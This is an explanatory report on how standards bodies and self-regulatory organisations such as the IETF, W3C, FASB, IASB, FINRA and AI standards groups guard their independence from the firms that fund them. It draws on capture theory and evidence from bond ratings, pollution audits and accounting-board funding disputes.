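# Independence safeguards in standards bodies funded by the firms they set rules for

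## The bodies, what they decide and who pays for them

Private organisations write many of the technical rules that industries use. They decide how a browser encrypts its traffic, when a company may count a sale as revenue, and what a stockbroker must check before recommending an investment. Legislatures sometimes write such rules, but in the internet, accounting, brokerage and now artificial intelligence, much of the work has gone to bodies that depend on money or staff from the firms the rules apply to.

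Firms that fund a standards body may expect a say in its decisions. Independence safeguards are the rules that these bodies adopt, or that governments impose on them, to keep funders from settling technical questions in their own favour. They include limits on funding, voting procedures, separation between fundraisers and rule-writers, disclosure of interests, and outside review. The subject became a current issue for AI in September 2026, when news outlets reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body for their own industry.

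A *standards body* is an organisation that writes technical rules which firms follow by choice, by contract or because law refers to them. A *self-regulatory organisation* (SRO) is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its member firms, is funded by them and usually operates under a government agency. A *member* is a firm or other organisation that has formally joined such a body, normally by signing an agreement and paying dues, and has gained rights in it by doing so. This report uses "board member" for the individuals who sit on accounting boards. A *technical judgment* is a decision that ought to rest on evidence and expertise, such as whether a protocol is secure or an AI model passes a test. Setting membership fees is not a technical judgment.

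### The internet and the web

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes the protocols that let computers exchange data across networks. It publishes them as numbered documents called RFCs, one of which specifies TLS 1.3, the current method for encrypting a connection between a browser and a website. The IETF cannot make anyone use its work, and it says in its introduction that it has no wish to "control, or even patrol" the internet. Equipment makers and network operators adopt RFCs because their systems have to work with others that already use them.

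The IETF has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and more than 7,000 people take part each year. All of them participate as individuals, even if their employers pay them to be there. Working groups decide by rough consensus, so they must answer objections but don't need unanimity or a vote. Appointed technical leaders must then approve a document before it becomes an RFC.

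The IETF (2026) budgeted revenue of $14.0 million for 2026, about a third of it from its three yearly meetings. In the IETF Administration LLC's *Statement of Activity*, the 2025 budget of $13.6 million includes $7.3 million in cash from the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, and another $1 million from it in matching gifts to the endowment. Registration fees account for $2.5 million and cash sponsorship for $1.6 million. Unaudited revenue had reached $18.1 million by the end of November 2025. Most of the excess over budget came from investment gains, but $918,514 of it was network equipment from Cisco, a large maker of networking hardware.

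The Internet Society (2026) received $58 million of its $66.2 million in 2025 revenue from Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that runs the .org domain, so it does not depend on technology firms' dues either. Much of the IETF's cash therefore comes indirectly from the people and organisations that rent .org addresses. In January 2024 the IETF (2024) announced that the Internet Society's support would continue until March 2029 and total $47.1 million from 2024 on.

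Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) in 1994 to develop standards for web pages and browsers. Unlike the IETF, it has members, 335 of them at the start of 2026, and a staff of about 50. According to W3C's *Who we are*, groups reach decisions by consensus, members review each standard before it becomes final, and a Technical Architecture Group is the highest authority on technical matters. Adoption is also voluntary, although some governments have written W3C's guidelines on access for disabled users into their rules for websites.

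Dues provide most of W3C's income. Its tax filing for 2024, as published by the non-profit data site Siviq, lists revenue of $8.7 million, of which $8.1 million is "program service" revenue, the line where a body of this kind would normally enter its dues. Dues vary with a member's size and country. Under the scale that took effect in July 2024, a US company with revenue of $1 billion or more pays $77,000 a year, a US non-profit pays $7,900, and a small organisation in a low-income country pays $953. The scale stops rising at $1 billion, so the largest technology companies pay the same as firms a hundredth of their size.

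### Company accounts

Two boards write most of the world's rules for company accounts, and their rules have much more direct legal backing. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) decides how American companies measure and report their finances, including when they count revenue and how early a bank must recognise that a loan may go bad. Its seven full-time members vote on each standard. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US agency that supervises securities markets, has the legal power to write accounting rules for listed companies, but it recognises the FASB's rules instead, which makes them binding on those companies. Many private firms follow the same rules by contract because their lenders ask for accounts in that form.

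The Financial Accounting Foundation, a separate non-profit, oversees the FASB and a sister board for the accounts of US state and local governments. The FASB's largest source of money is the accounting support fee, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies with listed securities to pay. CFO Dive, a trade news site, reported that the 2026 fee fell 11% from $32.8 million the year before. That puts it at about $29 million, a little over half of the FASB's budgeted expenses of $55.3 million. Publishing income and reserves cover the rest.

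The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) sets the accounting rules usually used outside the United States. It belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a non-profit with its main office in London. More than 140 jurisdictions require the IASB's standards, according to the IFRS Foundation (2025), but they bind a company only once its country, or the European Union, has adopted them. The board has had 14 seats, and the Foundation's trustees plan to cut it to 10 by the end of 2028, largely to save money, according to World Accounting Report's *Editorial*.

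The pressure on the IFRS Foundation's costs comes from how it raises its income. No worldwide law obliges companies to pay, so it relies on contributions from jurisdictions, companies, audit firms and other users of its standards, as well as income from licences and subscriptions. Some jurisdictions collect their share from firms through a levy, while others pay from public funds. Income fell from £68 million in 2024 to £66 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Accounting, ESG Body Cuts Costs, Seeks Funding* (2026), and the Foundation has acknowledged that it needs a new funding model. It also uses this income to fund a second board, which writes standards for reporting on climate and other sustainability risks. The Foundation ended 2025 with a surplus of £1.7 million after a loss the year before. The IFRS Foundation (2026) attributed this partly to cost cuts and partly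 to one-off factors, including when some jurisdictions' contributions arrived.

### US brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the one full SRO in this group. It writes conduct rules for the firms that buy and sell securities for American customers, examines those firms, and punishes violations. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* describes a statutory mission that covers federal securities law as well as FINRA's own rules. Penalties range from fines to expulsion, which generally ends a firm's business because federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to belong. A Board of Governors drawn from member firms and the public runs FINRA under SEC supervision.

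FINRA is also far richer than the others, with expected operating revenue of $1,623 million in 2026 (FINRA, 2026), more than a hundred times the IETF's. Much of it comes from two charges on brokers: the Gross Income Assessment, which rises with a firm's revenue, and the Trading Activity Fee, which rises with the volume of shares traded. Other regulators pay FINRA about $110 million more to do work for them. Both charges on brokers bring in more when markets do well, so good years leave a surplus. FINRA gave its members $150 million in rebates in 2025 and still reported net income of $252.8 million, of which $222.2 million came from investment returns.

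### Artificial intelligence

The European Union's AI Act sets broad duties in law and leaves the detail to standards bodies. It requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control data quality and allow for human oversight. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021, which is drafting the standards that specify what those duties involve. A firm that follows a *harmonised standard*, one the European Commission has requested and accepted, is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. Experts join through their national standards organisations, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Their employers usually pay for their time, while the national organisations and the Commission contribute to the running of CEN and CENELEC. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended the committee's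 May 2025 meeting in Stavanger, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

The Frontier Model Forum is a much looser body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, within days of a White House event at which leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes technical reports and recommended practices on topics such as testing models for dangerous capabilities, none of which have legal force. The member companies pay for it and supply much of the expertise.

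| Body | Who makes the rules | Who pays | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Individual volunteers, by rough consensus; appointed technical leaders approve | Internet Society, meeting fees, sponsors ($14.0m budgeted for 2026) | None; adoption is voluntary |
| W3C | Member organisations, staff and outside participants, by consensus | Mainly member dues ($8.7m revenue in 2024) | None of its own; some accessibility rules refer to its guidelines |
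| FASB | Seven board members | Listed companies, through a compulsory fee, plus publishing income ($55.3m expenses budgeted for 2026) | Binding on US listed companies through the SEC |
| IASB | A board of 14, due to shrink to 10 | Jurisdictions, companies, audit firms, licence income (£66m in 2025 for the whole IFRS Foundation) | Binding where a jurisdiction adopts the standards |
| FINRA | Board of Governors from industry and the public, under the SEC | Brokers, through compulsory fees ($1,623m expected in 2026) | Binding on member firms; fines and expulsion |
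| JTC 21 | Experts who join through national standards organisations | Experts' employers, national organisations, European Commission | Voluntary, but a harmonised standard gives a presumption of compliance with the AI Act |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies and Forum staff | Member companies | None |

### Why firms pay, and why governments let them

Brokers and American listed companies have no choice but to pay. The other bodies have to offer firms a reason to pay, and for internet and web standards that reason is compatibility. An encryption protocol is worthless to a browser maker if websites do not use it, so rivals who agree on little else have a common interest in one specification. A shared forum is a cheap way to get it, since W3C's top membership fee of $77,000 is well below the yearly cost of one senior engineer.

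The engineers are the larger contribution, and none of the budgets above include them. The people who know how a protocol fails under load, or how a bank values an unusual loan, mostly work for the firms concerned. A company that sends them to a working group pays their salaries and travel. In return, it learns early what standards are coming and can argue for designs that suit its products. Their involvement partly benefits everyone, since a rule written without them may not work. A body could therefore refuse all corporate funding and still depend on corporate staff.

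Firms also fund these bodies to avoid direct regulation by the state. Brokers accepted a self-regulatory organization in the 1930s, when the alternative was direct policing by the new SEC, and FINRA descends from the association they formed. Companies that complain about the FASB have seldom asked for the SEC or Congress to write accounting rules instead. It is harder to establish how far the same motive explains the AI bodies. The timing of the Frontier Model Forum's launch suggests that it played a part, though the founding companies also had practical reasons to share information about testing.

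Governments save money. FINRA's $1.6 billion does not come out of the federal budget. The IFRS Foundation similarly argues that countries using its standards avoid the expense of maintaining their own. Its entire 2025 income, divided among 140 jurisdictions, would be less than half a million pounds each. Governments are also attracted by the expertise these bodies provide. Few ministries employ people who could design a routing protocol or a test for a machine-learning system, and people who can often earn more elsewhere. For the internet, governments also face the difficulty that none of them could impose a protocol on the rest of the world alone.

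Speed is the weakest of the usual reasons for leaving rules to standards bodies. A standards body can revise a rule without waiting for a parliament, and the FASB and IASB amend theirs every year, but getting hundreds of experts to agree also takes time. In October 2025, as part of an exceptional package of measures, the boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21, their joint committee on artificial intelligence, to hand six of its most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in it, so that the standards would be ready by the last quarter of 2026 (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025).

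## What independence means and how to tell whether it held

A standards body is independent if it can reach and publish a technical judgment that its funders dislike. Suppose a committee has to decide whether an encryption chip is secure, and the chip's maker provides a third of the committee's budget. The committee is independent if it could announce that the chip is insecure and carry on with its work, even if it finds nothing wrong. The definition includes publication because an unpublished finding can't protect the people who use the chip.

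People often confuse independence with other qualities. Neutrality means having no preference between outcomes. Few standards bodies are neutral in that sense; a chip security committee, for example, exists to favour secure chips over insecure ones. Balance concerns who has a seat. The committee could give equal numbers of seats to chip makers, buyers and academics and still lack independence if a chip maker funds the academics' laboratories. Expertise is knowledge of the subject. The chip maker's engineers probably know more about its chip than anyone, but they may not be free to share what they know. Legitimacy is acceptance, among the people a rule affects, of the body's right to make it. A body can keep its legitimacy for years after losing its independence, and an independent body can lose legitimacy by ignoring sound objections.

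### What counts as capture

Independence can fail in a single case, such as a decision about one chip, whereas capture is a lasting tilt of a body's decisions towards the interests of those it governs and against its stated purpose. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the 1971 paper.

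Stigler was writing about governments. In his account, an industry obtains favourable rules from a political party in exchange for votes and resources, such as campaign contributions. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railroads with long hauls faced less competition from them. States with longer average rail hauls allowed heavier trucks, as did states with more trucks on farms and better roads. Together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served a single railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

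In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) object to inferring purposes from effects in this way, because every rule redistributes income and a researcher who looks for winners will find some. They also distrust an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney assured a railroad president that the new Interstate Commerce Commission would come to share the railroads' view as it aged. The letter proves only that Olney expected capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as a sign that capture happened.

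Carpenter and Moss therefore set a higher standard. They define capture as an industry, by its own "intent and action", repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own interests. They expect anyone alleging capture to give an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, and to show that policy moved away from it towards the industry. The evidence should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for this shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Carpenter and Moss concede that this standard may cause researchers to miss real cases, but they think false alarms are more common. They treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, whereas under strong capture it would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime.

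A private body's stated purpose can stand in for the public interest. This makes the first requirement easier to meet, because the body has usually written its purpose down. However, firms could found a body with a purpose that suits them.

Firms can also win in private rule-making without using money as leverage. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied the IASB and the two organisations behind 85% of international product standards, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). For their book *New Global Rulers*, they surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews. As they explain in The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), success depended on learning early what was on the agenda and presenting a united position. American institutions helped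 firms do this in finance and European institutions helped them do it in manufacturing, so US interests tended to prevail in financial rules and European interests in product standards. This kind of advantage does not meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture, but it could arise even in a body whose funding raised no concerns.

### Does whoever pays decide?

People commonly suspect that these bodies favour the firms that fund them. The reasoning is that the firms can withhold money, and the decision-makers know this and want the body to survive.

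The argument about payers depends on a threat that works, even if nobody states it. *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) sets out when a threat gives one party power over another. The threatened party must understand what the other expects, regard the sanction as a loss, consider that loss worse than complying, and believe the other party would impose it. Each step of the argument can fail on one of these conditions.

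Firms that can't easily withhold money from a standards body can still withhold other things. US brokers and listed companies have to pay their fees, which are compulsory. A W3C member can leave, but even the highest dues make up less than 1% of the consortium's revenue. A browser maker that left would also lose its say in specifications that its product has to follow, so its threat to leave might not be credible. But even a compulsory fee doesn't oblige a firm to lend engineers or open a model for testing. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, describes how government AI safety institutes rely on companies for access to the most advanced models, which creates a risk of capture.

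A standards body can keep its technical staff from knowing how much each firm gave, but it can hardly hide that the industry as a whole funds it. Decision-makers who work for member firms may also know exactly what their employers want.

*They value the body's survival.* Some will care more about their professional reputation, or about the people who rely on the chip. The IETF doesn't pay its volunteers, and they could walk away if it closed. But their employers do pay them, so their own careers may be at stake even when the body's budget is safe. Stigler similarly thought it useless to preach at commissioners who favoured the railroads. He thought reformers would have to change the commission's political support and reward commissioners "on a basis unrelated to their services".

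Depending on firms' money doesn't necessarily lead a standards body to favour them if its survival also depends on trust. Firms want a standard partly because customers and other firms will accept it, and a security certificate is worth little if everybody believes the chip maker wrote it for itself. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) formally models this argument. The owner of a technology chooses a certifier, which studies the technology and then endorses it, declines to, or asks for changes. Users then decide whether to adopt it. A tough certifier is less likely to approve the technology, but its approval persuades more users, so the owner will not always choose the friendliest one.

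The model also predicts that owners of attractive technologies can choose friendlier certifiers and make fewer concessions to users. *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, by Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, compared this prediction with the rules of real organisations and found that the more an organisation catered to the firms sponsoring a technology, the fewer concessions it asked of them. Friendlier organisations also tended to have better standards, so a body's closeness to its sponsors is poor evidence that its standards are bad.

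Firms have the most reason to protect users' trust when users can recognise a weak standard and refuse it. Most buyers of an encryption chip cannot test it. A patient whose records leak from a hospital's computers never chose the chip, and by the time the leak comes to light, the chip's maker may have sold millions. The need for trust is therefore a much stronger safeguard against a bad web format, which visibly fails to work, than against a bad safety rule, whose failure appears years later and harms outsiders.

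### One firm or the whole industry

Single-member pressure comes from one firm or a small bloc that wants a result other members oppose. Industry-wide pressure occurs when most or all of the paying firms want the same weaker rule. A safeguard can work very well against single-member pressure and do nothing about industry-wide pressure.

Suppose twenty chip makers each pay 5% of a committee's budget, and a funding cap forbids any of them to pay more. If one maker fails the security test and threatens to leave, the committee stands to lose 5% of its income, and the nineteen rivals whose chips passed have good reason to defend the result. But if the committee proposes a test that would force all twenty to redesign their chips, together they can threaten the entire budget without breaching the cap. Voting rules have the same weakness, since they let nineteen makers outvote one but don't help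 when all twenty oppose a test. Recusal works while there are disinterested people to take over, but if every maker has the same stake, only outsiders can decide.

Industry-wide pressure may also be easier to organise. Carpenter and Moss suggest that firms can agree more easily to call for lighter regulation, which cuts costs for all of them, than to call for barriers to entry, which help some firms and hurt others. They call the resulting weakening of rules or enforcement *corrosive capture*. A body's record of resisting individual members is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a demand from all of them.

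The two kinds of pressure can also arise over the same rule. Stigler described how US oil refiners benefited from limits on imported oil but did not receive import quotas in proportion to their size. In late 1959 the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8%. An industry can be united on whether to have a rule and divided on its details, so it makes sense to identify the pressure behind each decision separately.

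This distinction matters for the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described the model under discussion as a self-regulatory body like the one for US brokers. The three firms hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. If they alone paid for it in equal shares, each would provide a third of its income. Their rivalry might still protect a test result that embarrassed one of them, but it would do little to protect a requirement that all three disliked. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that fast innovation, concentrated resources and firms' superior information make capture more likely, and gives AI as a prime example.

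### Four questions for an episode

Researchers have no agreed way to measure capture, and an article in ProMarket adds that they also lack qualified auditors who could apply such a measure without bias. For a single dispute, though, an outsider can get some way with public records and four questions:

1. Did the body or its technical staff have a technical position before the pressure began?
2. Did the outcome move from that position towards what the firms wanted?
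3. Did the body give a technical reason for the move?
4. Did it later reverse the change?

A draft standard, a test result or a staff recommendation can establish a body's earlier position. The reason given for changing it has to address the evidence behind it, so "members raised concerns" would not count. Later reversal of the change is the least reliable sign, because a body may reverse a change when the original reason was bad, but also when new evidence has appeared or someone else has started to press from the other side. A lasting change may have been right, or the firms may still be getting their way.

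| Earlier position | Outcome moved | Technical reason | Later reversed | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Not needed | Not applicable | Independence held |
| Yes | Yes | None, or one that fails on inspection | Either | Independence failed |
| Yes | Yes | One that outsiders can confirm | No | The firms persuaded the body |
| Yes | Yes | One that outsiders cannot check | Either | Open; a reversal without new evidence adds to suspicion |
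| No | Cannot tell | Either | Either | Open; look for another baseline |

The test is easier to meet than Carpenter and Moss's because it requires evidence that firms pressed for a change, but not proof that they meant to harm the public. It also supports a narrower conclusion, since one bad result shows only that independence failed on that occasion, and a claim of capture would need a series of bad results. If no firm ever objected to the body's position, its independence remains untested.

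### Hard cases

A committee sometimes changes a rule in a funder's favour because the funder is right. If a chip maker's engineers show that the committee's test wrongly fails sound chips at high temperatures, the committee may correct the test so that the chip passes. It has still moved towards a funder under pressure, and only its reason for doing so distinguishes this from surrender. Bachrach and Baratz describe a sentry with a gun who orders a man to halt. The man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, and he would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too. They call this authority rather than power. The equivalent question for the committee is whether it would have accepted the same temperature data from somebody who paid nothing. An independent laboratory that repeated the measurements would help a lot in answering it. Interviewing the members would help less because,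 as Bachrach and Baratz observe, people with mixed motives, such as a young man who always obeys his rich uncle, may not know why they comply. If only the chip maker has the data, the case has to stay open.

A committee may also share its funders' outlook before any dispute begins. If all its members had trained at chip makers, they might sincerely regard a certain kind of attack as somebody else's problem. Carpenter and Moss discuss this as *cultural capture*, a term from the legal scholar James Kwak, and they require the same proof of deliberate effort by firms as for any other kind of capture. Someone asking the four questions would find no pressure and no movement. A better baseline here is the view of competent people outside the industry, such as academic cryptographers or a standards body in another country.

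The hardest case is a body that never takes up a subject its funders dislike. The chip committee might never test for the attack that every chip on the market would fail, and nobody would have to write a draft, cast a vote or make a threat. Bachrach and Baratz called this kind of agenda control "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues. They also describe a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass, and who would have a perfect legislative record but very little power over Congress. A board that proposed only what its funders would accept could look equally successful.

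*Nondecisions and Power* (Debnam, 1975) objected that the concept is too confused to be an analytic tool, because it mixes covert control with bias built into an institution, and that the ordinary study of decisions can serve the same purpose. Debnam is at least partly right about standards bodies, since keeping a subject off the agenda often requires a decision. For example, a committee may decline a proposed work item, or a staff paper may recommend a test that no one follows up. The four questions apply to these decisions too, with the proposal as the earlier position. When there is no record of a proposal, an investigator can still compare the body's agenda with those of other bodies working on the same technology. A conspicuous gap would justify suspicion, though the committee may have lacked the money for the work or anyone who knew how to design the test.

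## Funding rules: caps, compulsory fees and many payers

A firm that dislikes a technical judgment can threaten to stop paying the body that made it. The threat has force only if the firm is free to stop and the body needs the money. Four of the five devices below are meant to remove one of those conditions. The fifth, a limit on spending the money raised from fines, is meant to reduce a regulator's incentive to impose more fines to fund itself.

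| Device | What it is | Effect on a threat to stop paying | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding cap | A limit on the share of income that may come from one payer or one class of payers | Limits how much a single payer can take away | W3C's top rate of dues works like one |
| Compulsory fee | A charge set by law or rule that firms cannot withhold | Removes the payer's choice | FASB, FINRA |
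| Many small payers | Income spread so widely that the body can afford to lose any one payer | Makes each departure cheap | W3C, early company gifts to the IASB |
| Endowment or unrelated income | Money from investments, sales or a source that the rules do not bind | Replaces the firms' money | IETF, and partly the IASB |
| Limit on spending fines | A rule that penalties may not pay for ordinary operations | None; it protects firms from the regulator | FINRA |

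A body that caps each payer's share of its funding can have the same budget as one with many payers and no cap. But the first body must turn money away or find new payers if a share would exceed the limit. Without a cap, the spread of payers can narrow when members merge or leave.

### Whether the source of payment matters

The closest causal evidence comes from bond ratings and pollution audits. A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscribing to the agencies' publications. Moody's then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. For nearly four years, the two agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors still paid S&P.

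*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's and Moody's ratings of 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors still paid S&P and issuers already paid Moody's, S&P's ratings were lower on average. After S&P began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was confined to bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where S&P had most to gain by pleasing the issuer. A change in the economy that affected both agencies cannot explain the result, because S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's. Some other change inside S&P in 1974 might, but it would also have to explain why only those bonds benefited.

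*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state requires heavily polluting plants to have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the existing system. For the other, they assigned auditors by lottery, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

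Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in their exhaust, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The trial introduced the central pool alongside other changes, so its results do not isolate the pool's effect. Plants could no longer pick lenient auditors, and auditors expected a second team to check their readings. Both changes would have affected behavior regardless of who paid the auditors.

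Both studies concern repeated verdicts on individual payers by someone the payer could replace, not the writing of rules. A standards body makes fewer decisions, each of which binds many payers, and a payer's rivals are often present and would notice a favour. Researchers can also recheck a chimney's emissions with a better instrument, but they can't measure what an accounting rule should have been. The evidence therefore applies more directly to a body that tests or certifies its funders' products than to one that only writes the standard.

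### Voluntary gifts to the IASB, and Enron's question

The IASB started work in 2001 without the power to charge anyone. Its trustees, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, raised the money. Volcker testified about this fundraising to the Senate Banking Committee on 14 February 2002 (*Senate Hearing 107-948*). The trustees had written to about 300 of the world's largest companies, and almost 150 had contributed. The budget was about $15 million a year. More than 30 central banks and international institutions together gave just over $1 million, and the major accounting firms paid about a third of the total.

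Each company's gift was small. Accountancy Age's *IASB fails to name all donors* put corporate giving at about $6 million for 2001, which averages roughly $40,000, or 0.3% of the budget, for each of 150 companies. The audit firms gave much more. If the "Big Five" of the time split their third equally, each paid around $1 million, or nearly 7%. They also had interests in common. David Tweedie, the IASB's first chairman, told the same hearing that auditors in the United States had demanded extra rules to protect themselves from lawsuits. A third of the budget from five firms in one trade is more dangerous than a third from 150 companies in dozens of trades, because the five could more easily agree on what they wanted.

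The audit firms' share remained large for years. When the IASB needed about €25 million a year, each of the Big Four firms left after Arthur Andersen's collapse was giving $2 million, according to a book chapter published by O'Reilly.

Enron, the Texas energy company that failed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses outside its accounts, was among the companies Volcker approached. On 23 February 2001 David Duncan, the Arthur Andersen partner in charge of Enron's audit, emailed four colleagues for advice. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2002) reproduces the message. At a colleague's request, Duncan had already asked Enron to consider giving money to the trust that supported the FASB. Volcker had since telephoned Enron's chairman, Ken Lay, to ask for $100,000 a year for five years for the international body. Enron's chief accounting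 officer, Rick Causey, was inclined to agree because the company wanted more "exposure and influence in rulemaking broadly", but he first wanted to know whether the money would "add any formal or informal access to this process", such as meetings with the trustees.

Volcker told the senators that Enron eventually agreed to half the sum and asked for an invoice, but that the IASB sent one and received nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Plan Sought to Shift Blame* reported that Senator Carl Levin, whose investigation uncovered the email, also thought Enron had pledged the money without paying it.

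The email is good evidence of what a donor hoped to buy, but it doesn't show that the IASB was selling it, since Enron never paid and no accounting rule changed as a result. It does show a limit to the protection that comes from having many small payers. Enron's $100,000 a year would have been about 0.7% of the budget, so the trustees could easily have done without it. But Causey was asking about access, and a body with 150 small donors can still invite them to meetings that other people do not hear about.

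The public could not judge the risk at first because the IASB had not named its donors. Its trustees responded to criticism by saying that the people who raised the money were separate from those who set the standards, according to Accountancy Age's *IASB says it is independent of corporate influence* (2002). When the trustees decided to publish a list, five donors refused to appear on it. By 2020 the IFRS Foundation was publishing names and amounts, including £502,776 collected through South Korea's accounting board and £18,949 from Portugal's central bank.

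Those years of voluntary giving also worried the SEC, which was considering whether American companies should use the IASB's rules. Larson and Kenny (2011) therefore examined, in *The financing of the IASB*, who the donors were and how widely they were spread across countries and interest groups. Such a study can show how much a body depends on one country or profession. To find out whether donors got anything in return, a researcher would have to match gifts to decisions, as Jiang, Stanford and Xie matched fees to ratings.

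Governments and national standards organisations now collect many of the contributions, so a single company has less leverage, but countries can still withhold money. According to the O'Reilly chapter, France was reluctant to pay when it disagreed with the IASB's work. The chapter also describes European Commission funding, which began in 2010, as a "pressure point" for European interests. Only just over a quarter of the countries that require the standards contribute, according to IFRS Foundation's *Trustees discuss strategic priorities transformation programme* (2025). Some contributors had cut or ended their payments, and inflation had reduced the value of the rest.

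Voluntary income is also hard to predict. Bloomberg Tax's *Accounting Rulemaker Set to Lose $6.5 Million, Needs New Funding* (2025) reported that the Foundation's managing director, Michel Madelain, told its advisory council in November 2025 to expect a loss of £5 million for the year. The year ended with a small surplus instead. Madelain wanted long-term arrangements to replace donations.

As a further safeguard, the Foundation keeps the money for its accounting board apart from the money for its sustainability board. A country that objects to climate reporting can pay for accounting standards alone. This stops a dispute over one board from cutting off the other's funding, but it also lets a payer withhold money from the board it dislikes without giving up anything it values. Separate accounts also don't stop objections to one board from affecting the other. In 2025 the SEC warned that it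 might reconsider letting foreign companies file under the IASB's rules because of the Foundation's support for the sustainability board, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Approves 5-Year Operating and Financing Plan for ISSB*.

### The FASB's compulsory fee

The FASB used to ask for donations too. At the 2002 hearing Senator Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the committee, complained that it went around "with a tin cup" and asked whether an automatic levy could replace donations. Volcker had considered a charge on listed companies but reported "no enthusiasm" for it among the exchanges or the companies. Congress created the levy anyway that July, in section 109 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

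The SEC's *Order Regarding Review of Financial Accounting Standards Board (“FASB”) Accounting Support Fee* (2025) explains that, under section 109, a body whose accounting rules the SEC recognises may recover its whole budget through an annual accounting support fee. The Financial Accounting Foundation, the FASB's parent, draws up a budget, which the SEC reviews before issuing an order finding that the fee is consistent with the Act. The Foundation then divides the fee among listed companies by market value and bills them in late April or early May. In 2024 it collected $42.9 million from 8,706 companies, CFO Dive reported, an average of about $4,900 each. The Foundation can charge less than the maximum, and by 2025 the fee had fallen to $32.8 million.

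Large companies pay the FASB far more than the average company does, but they have no more power to withhold the fee than small ones. A company that objects to a new accounting rule must still pay, and could escape the fee only by giving up its listing. Of the funding devices discussed here, this gives the strongest protection against pressure from a single member. The FASB can also write a rule that all its payers dislike, because they have no right to stop paying even if they act together.

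Payers can still lobby whoever controls the fee. Sarbanes said at the hearing that private interests "go hard at FASB" and, if that fails, press Congress to do it for them. Volcker described a similar experience at the IASB, saying that any pressure on the trustees had come through the political process and none from individual companies.

### Congress and the tax disclosure rule

In late 2023 the FASB issued a rule requiring companies to disclose more about the income taxes they pay, including any country or state that receives 5% or more of the total. Investors supported the rule but the business lobby did not, according to Thomson Reuters' *House GOP Calls for IRS, SEC Funding Cuts*. Fifteen House Republicans had urged the board to drop the plan, arguing that foreign competitors would learn too much about American companies' operations and tax strategies.

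In July 2025, the dispute over the FASB's tax disclosure rule spread to its fee. A House Appropriations Committee spending proposal would have barred the SEC from approving the board's budget until it withdrew the rule, as Bloomberg Government's *GOP Targets Accounting Board Funds Over Tax Disclosure Rules* (2025) reported. The FASB receives no federal money that Congress could withhold, but Tax Policy Center's *Congress Moves To Allow Large Corporations To Continue To Hide Tax Payments* notes that the board's close relationship with the SEC gives Congress broad authority over it. The committee said the rule did not fit the requirements of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an argument that concerned the board's powers and not whether investors needed the information.

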